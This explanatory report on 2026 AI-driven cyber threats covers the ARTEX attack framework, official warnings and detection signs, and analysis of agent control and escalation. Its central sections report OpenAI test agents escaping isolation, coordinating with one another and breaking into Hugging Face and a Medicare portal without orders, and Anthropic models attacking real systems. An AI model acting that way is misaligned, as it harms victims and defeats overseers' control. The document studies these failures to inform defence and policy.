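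The FBI warned on 13 November that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law (alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning*, 2026). Some went from first targeting a system to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. After another group compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of companies' data, there were attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Even if none succeeded, the attempts show how many organisations one supplier can expose.

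Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the public internet by early November, and the FBI thought the number of installations was probably much higher. Some of the panels may belong to legitimate testers, so the figure is better evidence of how far the tool has spread than of how many criminals use it.

The FBI found mostly Chinese models on the attackers' control panels, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which was cheap and showed no visible guardrails against this kind of work. This removes the safeguard that worked in 2025, because American agencies can't count on a Chinese developer to warn them as Anthropic did, and nobody monitors a downloaded copy. Amazon also found that groups linked to China were using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then using the stolen accounts to power further thefts. A developer who traced one of those sessions would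 find a victim's account.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, extended the warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. The bureau reported campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so an allied analyst who took the term literally would misread the notice.

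The FBI described very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and use of newly found credentials as signs that an agent is at work. ARTEX may also produce bursts of traffic, create accounts within seconds, and leave the word "artex" in file names or software labels. Attackers can easily change a label, and the FBI warned that they may substitute reassuring words such as "authorized". Speed is harder to hide, because an attacker who slows down gives up much of the advantage of using an agent. But legitimate automated testing is also fast, so speed alone does not prove that an operator is hostile.

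The notice also lists 102 internet addresses that attackers had used. The FBI advised organisations to check the addresses before blocking any, because cloud companies reassign them and an innocent customer may now be using one. Beaumont had wanted this kind of detail from Anthropic. It helps defenders recognise the attackers' machines but identifies few of the attackers themselves.

The operators are mostly unknown. The FBI named no suspects, announced no arrests, and did not specify which American agencies the attackers had targeted. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, while Amazon described several separate groups with links to China. Finding ARTEX on a network is therefore weak evidence of who put it there, and investigators need other ways to trace an operator.

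The November alert came out amid failures at Microsoft 365, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at large banks. According to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), no evidence had emerged by 17 November that ARTEX caused any of these outages. Officials who blamed ARTEX anyway would have overstated the threat, and might have looked for a foreign attacker behind a technical fault.

### Attacks on public bodies and automatic containment

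CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) confirmed that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at US federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers had used several tools, including ARTEX and a similar one called Cairn.

Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, and "numerous" attacks could mean twenty or two thousand. The departments of Defense, the Treasury and Justice, the CIA, the FBI and ODNI had all disclosed breaches in recent weeks. Greig gives these as context and does not say that agents caused each one. Companies that help victims of attacks told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100% more breaches over the past month than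 a year earlier, but that increase includes attacks without AI, and these companies see only the victims who call them. CISA could help assessors a great deal by publishing a monthly count of incidents involving agents, by sector, even without naming the victims.

The FBI and CISA both want organisations to prepare their response in advance. The FBI recommends automating basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and having staff review it afterwards. This is a pre-authorised response, a defensive step that officials or managers have approved beforehand. CISA asks organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", so a person still has to start them.

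Waiting for the morning shift to respond is risky when an intruder can take control in under three hours. But the harm from a false alarm depends on the action taken. Cancelling an employee's password wastes an afternoon, whereas cutting off a hospital's patient records at night could hurt someone. A hospital could sensibly automate password cancellation and have a doctor or duty manager decide whether to cut off records. In another setting, the FBI advises that internal AI tools which read emails or invoices from outside should not be able to make payments or alter records without human approval.

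### The March 2026 report on highly autonomous agents

Some researchers had expected agents to go much further than ARTEX. In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" (HACCAs), which its researchers summarised in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. A HACCA would independently conduct a whole campaign of the kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The researchers' example of such a campaign is the theft of millions of security clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which Chinese intelligence carried out over months inside federal networks.

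The 2025 campaign doesn't meet this definition, because people approved the important steps. The public accounts of ARTEX don't show an agent sustaining a campaign for months on its own either. The researchers thought that HACCAs could be technically feasible before the end of the decade, but acknowledged the limits of extrapolating from current trends. OpenAI's models have since broken through the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. That brings part of the threshold closer, but it doesn't show that an agent could survive for months while defenders tried to remove it.

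The Institute expected states to be the most likely to adopt agents early, since they have the money and expertise, with government contractors also among the first. States have a strong incentive to use agents because skilled people are scarce. Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the invasion as the initial resources ran out, and agents could ease such a shortage. As costs fall and components become easier to obtain, a mid-level criminal group might gain skills that only the NSA's elite hacking unit has today.

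ARTEX spread differently. An engineer released it to everybody, and within about three months both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. States may still be the first to build a true HACCA, since that would take much more than downloading a free tool. But a hospital that expected to have several years to prepare between the first state use and the first criminal use would not have had that time with ARTEX.

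The researchers treat a HACCA as a tool that could become a threat actor. A design flaw might lead it away from its objective, an adversary might subvert it, or several agents might interact in ways nobody planned. A system that could defeat an enemy's defences might also be able to resist its owner's attempts to switch it off. The researchers consider such a loss of control unlikely but very serious. A threat model would need two entries for a HACCA. The first would cover the state that deploys it, and analysts can study that state's aims as usual. The second would cover the agent after its operator has lost control, and analysts would have to ask what computing power and access it needed to keep running, and who could cut them off.

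*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a good objection to the most dramatic scenario, in which a model extracts itself and runs in the wild. Matt Tait, formerly an information security specialist at GCHQ, put the chance of Anthropic's most capable models doing this at "zero", because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which are found almost only in data centres. That argument is much weaker for smaller open-weight models. It also depends on an escaped model being unable to use somebody else's data centre, and the thefts Amazon described show that human criminals, at least, can already steal access to AI services.

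The Institute's researchers suggest making HACCAs and hostile use of agents a formal collection priority for US intelligence. This seems worth doing even for someone who agrees with Tait, because it would cost much less than rebuilding national defences and the evidence might show that the danger is smaller than the researchers fear.

### How the sceptics' claims have held up

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the best general case against alarm. Written after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it argues that AI makes existing attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible, and that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational". Its representative case is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT but directed every stage. On this view, governments should strengthen ordinary defences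 before planning for speculative worst cases.

Late-2026 evidence strongly supports the claim about methods. CISA, which has investigated the incidents, reports that agentic tools increase the speed and scale of attacks and the variety of routes attackers try, but do not change attackers' tactics or the vulnerabilities they target.

CSIS's view that AI was not finding new flaws at scale also still holds, though less securely. In November Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while breaching universities in Asia. One alleged case doesn't show discovery at scale, but it is a reason for assessors to check CSIS's view again in a few months.

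The judgement that autonomous attacks were largely aspirational is now out of date. By November, Amazon was describing tools like ARTEX as supporting sustained operations with minimal human intervention, and CISA was responding to them across several levels of government. CSIS had allowed for this by adding "for now" to its point about human operators. Its caution about complete independence still looks right, because people continue to set the objectives.

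CSIS expects moderately resourced groups to benefit most from AI, because beginners often can't spot a model's mistakes, but the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets. Amazon's finding that smaller groups can now run several campaigns at once fits CSIS's account, but Chinese state hackers, who were already skilled, have adopted ARTEX too. Until investigators publish more about the skills of the people they catch, an assessor could say with moderate confidence that agents lower the skill an attacker needs.

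Other sceptics argue that established security controls can handle the problem. In September 2026 Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, told Johnson that companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this would sacrifice some capability and speed. Hartman and others were mainly responding to alarm about agents that had broken into systems without orders. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, dismissed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Amodei had not explained how the swarm would persist or escape law enforcement.

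Official advice supports the sceptics. CISA tells organisations to expose fewer systems, install updates promptly, require stronger login checks, limit permissions and divide up their networks, all measures that predate AI agents. But this advice doesn't show that the measures worked. To find out, investigators would have to compare organisations that had them with similar ones that didn't, and CISA is well placed to start with the incidents it has handled.

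Controls also have to be installed to work. The Stack reported that when Anthropic published its account in 2025, the security professional Daniel Card complained that most organisations couldn't even get people to stop using bad passwords. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. Defenders could tolerate some of those weaknesses when attackers lacked the time to look for them.

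CSIS says the change is in timelines, not type. An assessor can accept that and still raise the threat level, because agents could let a gang attack more organisations with the same techniques and success rate. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a gang that goes from attacking thirty organisations a year to three hundred will go from three victims to thirty.

### What changes in the threat model

Most of the "intent" column can stay the same, since the operators still want secrets and money. In the "ability" column, analysts now have to record which models and tools a group can get and how much computing power it can buy or steal, as well as how many trained hackers it has.

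Agents increase the number of potential targets. A small supplier may once have been safe because no skilled hacker would spend a week on it. An agent can try it along with hundreds of others, and breaching it may give the attacker a way into a bank or a ministry. Assessors should also plan for simultaneous attacks. A national response team that can handle five serious incidents at a time could be overwhelmed if twenty hospitals are attacked in the same week, even if an attack on any one hospital is unlikely.

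Warning time shrinks both during an attack and before it. An intrusion that takes less than three hours leaves little time to consult anyone. Attackers were using ARTEX in the month its developer released it, and the FBI's alert came about three months later. Analysts who wait for a pattern of victims will often be late, so they also need to watch for new tools being released. Most hacking tools on GitHub never matter much, and people would soon ignore warnings about every one. A better trigger for a warning would be a second sign, such as a rapid rise in copies of the tool or in control panels visible on the public internet.

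## Agents that broke into systems without orders: Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In June and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing its agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and the Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. No person chose these targets, whereas hostile people chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign and the ARTEX attacks. An analyst looking for a hostile operator behind the break-ins would not have found one.

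### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, and a research model that the company never meant to release. Testers had switched off the safeguards used in customers' versions to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. Agents got onto the internet anyway on 8 July, as agents had at least once before, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

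The research groups METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' records. They identified about 1,200 agents that had coordinated with one another, exchanging some 70,000 messages, and about 700 that went on to join the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The 700 joined at different times during the attack. Hugging Face's records show about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*), an average of two or three a minute.

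The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers (processing units) behind Hugging Face's dataset service. They gained administrator control of one computer cluster. They also downloaded four private source code repositories and altered another, but the change never reached the live product. During the intrusion, they used other people's accounts at outside companies. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

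The agents, which were trying to do well on a test, broke into a company that many AI developers depend on, but they did modest damage compared with what their access would have allowed. A criminal gang with the same administrator control might have stayed for months or demanded a ransom.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data.

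On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research network, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

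iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted. For several days, then, law enforcement had a report of an intrusion and no reason to doubt that a hostile operator was behind it.

OpenAI's account of the exchange on 20 July describes Hugging Face's suspect only as "an attacker", with no name or country. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence was consistent with several explanations. A criminal might have broken into OpenAI and worked from there, a state might have wanted to embarrass an American company, or an OpenAI employee might have acted maliciously. An investigator relying on experience would probably have ranked an escaped OpenAI test among the least likely explanations. Asking OpenAI wouldn't have settled the matter either,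 because on 17 July it still thought it might be one of the victims.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating with others in an unexpected way, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of security test that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

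The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut the service down, blocked the routes they knew about and let the security tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, and that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

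The tools produced alerts, but nobody put them together. Intelligence agencies have had similar failures themselves, so they should be careful about accepting "we have monitoring" as an answer from a developer. It is more useful to ask who can halt a test at three in the morning, and whether that person has ever done it.

Stopping the models was also slow. OpenAI began containment on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Hugging Face, which had no control over the models, had stopped the attack on its systems by cutting off access sixteen days before that last shutdown.

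### Limits on the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research wrote 91 pages on the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the signs in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, or the week after the attack, when OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. The researchers could therefore say much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI had behaved reasonably.

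The three researchers also had only six days on OpenAI's premises to get through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 detailed transcripts, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, semi-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". One of the agents had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR did not believe that it had deceived them but said there was no way to confirm this.

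METR was still grateful for the access, which included the models' written reasoning, and said it set an excellent precedent. That seems right, since few companies let outsiders read such records after an embarrassing failure, but it is still a weak precedent when the company under investigation chooses the dates.

OpenAI's own publications had gaps too. When Hugging Face published a detailed account on 29 July, OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, a contrast Forlini (2026) complained about in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The fuller report in August left out the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Those instructions matter to an assessor because agents blandly asked to solve a puzzle would be more worrying than agents ordered to succeed at any cost.

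In the August report, OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". Less than two weeks later, Nolan (2026) described in Fortune how another swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Analysts should therefore treat any count of such incidents based on voluntary disclosure as a minimum, even though OpenAI might argue that taking over a wiki isn't an offensive operation.

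An analyst could reasonably have high confidence that the agents carried out the attack, because the two companies' evidence matched. The analyst should have less confidence in any account of why OpenAI failed to stop them, because nearly all the information about that comes from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to the Hugging Face incident, describing it as testing by OpenAI that demonstrated advanced techniques and as a sign of both opportunities and risks. Nobody in the Australian government yet knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of the government's systems five weeks earlier.

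Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data, without OpenAI or Services Australia noticing.

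OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

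| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim learned of it | By 13 July, from its own systems | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connected it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned that OpenAI's agents did it | 21 July, from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |

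The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 days after its security team had recorded the incident. The government then took another nine days to pass the news on.

The wording of the email may explain some of the nine. OpenAI's subject was a "security vulnerability", and it wrote that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. Services Australia's staff treated this like any such tip and checked whether the flaw was real. That was sensible, but the agency's procedures dealt only with the flaw in its statistics website. The email also revealed that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government system, which is a matter for ministers rather than technicians.

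The harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read some of the portal's internal files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it kept access to the portal. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was slightly more guarded, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

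### What the prime minister and OpenAI said

Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. He said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", and added that a similar event elsewhere might be more serious (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Those statements are consistent, and an assessor should likewise record both the harm a near miss caused and the harm it could have caused.

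OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it accepted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. It also called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and an emerging global challenge. That is partly true, but the need to email the right person promptly is not new. OpenAI later told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

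### The rules Australia proposed

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Legislation is due in 2027.

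The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned from its own agencies. One proposes a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Several Australian experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The law firm Sparke Helmore describes AI systems that gain access without human intervention as a new and evolving category of cyber risk, and has examined how existing criminal and privacy laws might apply.

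The lack of intent is a problem for criminal lawyers as well as threat analysts. Hacking offences generally apply to people who meant to get in, and nobody at OpenAI meant to get into the Medicare portal. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, liability would depend instead on what the company did to keep its agent under control, which investigators can find out from records. Threat assessors could likewise examine how a company controls its agents.

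The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". The department also found that Australia's procedures for cyber incidents work well against malicious activity but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The department judged that more incidents were likely, citing later revelations from OpenAI and Anthropic about comparable ones outside Australia.

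The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do all these checks would come from. It's a good question, because METR and Redwood had three specialists at OpenAI for six days and still had to rely on AI for much of the reading. A reporting law will also do little about breaches a company hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't notice that its agent had entered the portal for up to 54 days.

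### Assessing a system that has no intent

Nobody intended harm at Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, so the standard formula, which depends on intent, would show no threat in either case. Analysts need a substitute for intent. Based on these cases, they could estimate the system's tendencies, its access, and the developer's ability to stop it.

A tendency is how often a system does something harmful in given conditions. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time and computing power. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the hardest 22%. The Medicare agent also tried the portal after another source had refused it. An analyst could judge from this, for example, that agents that cannot finish a task by permitted means are likely to try forbidden ones if they have hours to do so, and then check that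 judgement against later incidents.

The Hugging Face figures, 700 out of 1,200, give a rate of 58% only among agents that had already joined an unauthorised conversation. The proportion among all agents under test must have been lower, and it may be far lower still for the public versions, which carry safeguards. OpenAI says those safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

Access covers what the agent can reach, such as the internet, other people's passwords and systems with unrepaired flaws. The developer controls some of this access and the potential victims control the rest. Services Australia could have protected its portal by finding and fixing the flaw first, whatever OpenAI did. Australian ministers drew the same lesson and want the government to use AI to search its own systems for flaws.

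A developer's ability to stop an agent depends on how soon it notices a problem, who may order a halt, and whether the halt reaches every copy. OpenAI did not recognise one attack until 20 July, seven days after it ended. An assessor who knew in June that on-call staff had let a suspicious test continue would have had good reason to rate OpenAI's ability to stop an agent as poor.

Suppose a developer runs its agents a billion times a year, and one run in ten million leads to an attempt to break into somebody else's system. That is 100 attempts a year. If one in ten would succeed, and the developer stops half of those in time, there are five break-ins a year. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did have billions of runs to review, and at that scale even a very rare tendency will produce incidents. Testing a model ten thousand times before release would probably not reveal a tendency this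 rare.

The calculation treats the runs as independent, which is a serious weakness. The runs at Hugging Face weren't independent, because once one agent had found a way in, hundreds of others used it within hours. An average of five break-ins a year might therefore mean one every couple of months, or none for a long time and then five at once. Governments that prepare for the average would be short of staff in the second case.

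Developers hold most of the evidence for all three terms. Police can watch a gang, and spies can intercept a ministry's orders, but only OpenAI could have searched its billions of runs. PM&C recommends that Australia consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Reports of misaligned behaviour are more useful to assessors. The alert of 27 June was the best warning anyone had of what happened two weeks later, but a law limited to breaches would not have covered it because it involved no outside victim. Assessors also need these reports to score such events on a warning scale.

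### Whether an agent can be a threat actor

Many people think this approach makes carelessness sound like a national security threat. In their view, the agents were OpenAI's equipment, and the company ran dangerous tests with the safeguards off, ignored its own alarms and told its victims late. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility from the institutions behind the systems. If they are right, governments need regulators and safety inspectors, and intelligence analysts have little to add.

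Incidents at Anthropic seem to support the same view. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to the article, "the cause was not a model deciding to break out". A single outside partner had built all the tests in which the incidents happened.

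The configuration error explains how the model reached a real website, but being told the website was fake doesn't fully explain why the model attacked it. In September, Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the record of one incident so that the model had more reason to think its target was real. Even then, Claude Mythos 5 went on the attack, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their exercises, sometimes tried to stop, never worked with other agents and never concealed what they had done.

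The equipment-failure reading fits Hugging Face less well, because the agents got past OpenAI's barriers by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Cotra told Axios that concentrating on barriers alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months. If she is right, a company could fix every lapse that OpenAI committed in July and still have an escape the following year. Better security would help by delaying escapes, but someone would still need to estimate what the agents tend to do.

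OpenAI's position should carry less weight than usual here, because calling the attack a critical shift in the security landscape makes the company's lapses look more forgivable. The events do support its report's claim that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. OpenAI's critics are tempted to emphasise negligence instead, because a court can fine a negligent company.

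Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "threat actor". If the term means anything that can break into a system without a person directing it, OpenAI's agents qualified in July. Security agencies usually mean something that also keeps its aims from one operation to the next and carries on when others try to stop it. There is little public evidence that the agents did this. They were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set, and when the company eventually shut the models down, they stayed down. The closest thing to persistence came on 19 July, when agents from a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. No person had arranged this, but it happened on a network that OpenAI could rebuild.

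For now, an assessor can reasonably list agents like these as a hazard and name the developer as responsible for controlling them, much as a government might list a chemical plant. This keeps pressure on the company and answers the objection that talk of rogue AI excuses people. Analysts would need to list an agent as an actor instead if it kept working against outside targets after its developer had seriously tried to shut it down.

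In the first days after a break-in, investigators don't know whether they are dealing with a hazard or an enemy, and the technical traces may look alike. They should therefore consider a developer's agent acting without orders as a possible culprit, along with criminals and states, and ask the large AI companies to search their records before anyone blames a country. In July, that search took OpenAI a day once its staff had a reason to look.

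## Escalation: the Chinese ship report and the crisis simulations

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials then examined the evidence more closely and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

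The chatbot was not an agent, since it only answered a question and people took the steps that followed, at human speed. But the incident shows how a software error can bring two nuclear-armed states close to a confrontation, and officials would have much less time to notice such an error if an agent acted on it directly. No publicly known crisis has escalated because an agent acted on an error, so the evidence comes from theory, analogy and simulation.

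### How the false report reached commanders

CNN first reported the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four people familiar with it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises their account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

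Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The report looked like any other, and apparently nothing in it marked the central claim as a chatbot's inference. Officials found out where the claim came from only when they re-examined the intelligence shortly before the planned boarding. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

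Officials have said almost nothing in public. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, the headquarters for US military operations in the Middle East, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, asking for inspector general investigations. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

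An anonymous source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but that probably overstates the danger. A boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic row, but China would not have had to respond with force. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to war.

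False reports about cargo are therefore older than AI, but one analyst can now turn a bad inference into a finished-looking report very quickly. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the American forces had no joint guidelines for catching them. Nobody has published a count of such errors, or an error rate for human analysts to compare it with, so we can't tell from this case whether AI has made American intelligence less accurate overall.

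No standard could meet the senators' goal of keeping every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence reports, just as none has kept out human errors. But ODNI's more modest rule on stating assumptions would have helped here. A sentence such as "This judgement rests on a chatbot's reading of a cargo manifest, which nobody has checked" would have given any commander a reason to wait.

The incident also gives little support to the common assurance that a person will always check what an AI system produces, because the analyst in that role missed the error. Defense One (2026) described research from the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the answer is wrong, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Officials had time to catch the error because crews had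 to prepare and aircraft had to fly. An automated system that acted on the chatbot's answer would have removed that delay.

Adversaries can make the same mistakes. Schuler notes that in September Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to build software for tracking American naval positions from public information. If such software confused a tanker with a warship, no American official could correct it.

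### How automated systems could escalate a conflict

Escalation at machine speed occurs when automated actions and reactions intensify a conflict faster than officials can review them. Suppose two rival states use agents to defend their networks and allow those agents to strike back at the source of an attack. The first state's agent detects a burst of traffic from a computer in the second state. The traffic may be a harmless scan or the work of a criminal who has taken over the computer, but the agent classifies it as an attack and disables the computer.

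The second state's agent now sees one of its computers go down and traces the cause to the first state. Unlike the first agent, it correctly classifies this as an attack. It disables two computers in return, and the first agent responds. Only the first judgement was wrong, but every later response is to real damage, so correcting the original mistake no longer ends the dispute.

An official who opens the agent's log a few minutes later finds a list of hostile acts by the other side, with its own actions recorded as responses. An official in the other capital finds the same events with the roles reversed. Each has to decide whether to stop first, while holding evidence that the other side started it. An agent could also start the process by misattributing an attack and striking back at the wrong country.

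The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares, already down that afternoon, lost roughly 600 more points in about five minutes and regained most of them within twenty. That September, the two US market regulators reported that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

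High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading increased volume, and the investor's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. Then the exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices began to recover.

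Each of these programs followed a rule that looked reasonable by itself, but the combination made prices collapse, and no program had to malfunction for that to happen. Tests of a single agent can miss this kind of danger because the outcome depends on how other parties' agents react.

The analogy understates the risk in one way and overstates it in another. A stock exchange can see all the trades and stop everyone at once, but nobody can do that for two hostile states. However, markets already contained thousands of programs built to react to one another at great speed. The number of states that let automated defences strike back without approval is not publicly known. If it is zero, the loop cannot start.

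### An illustration with two automated defences

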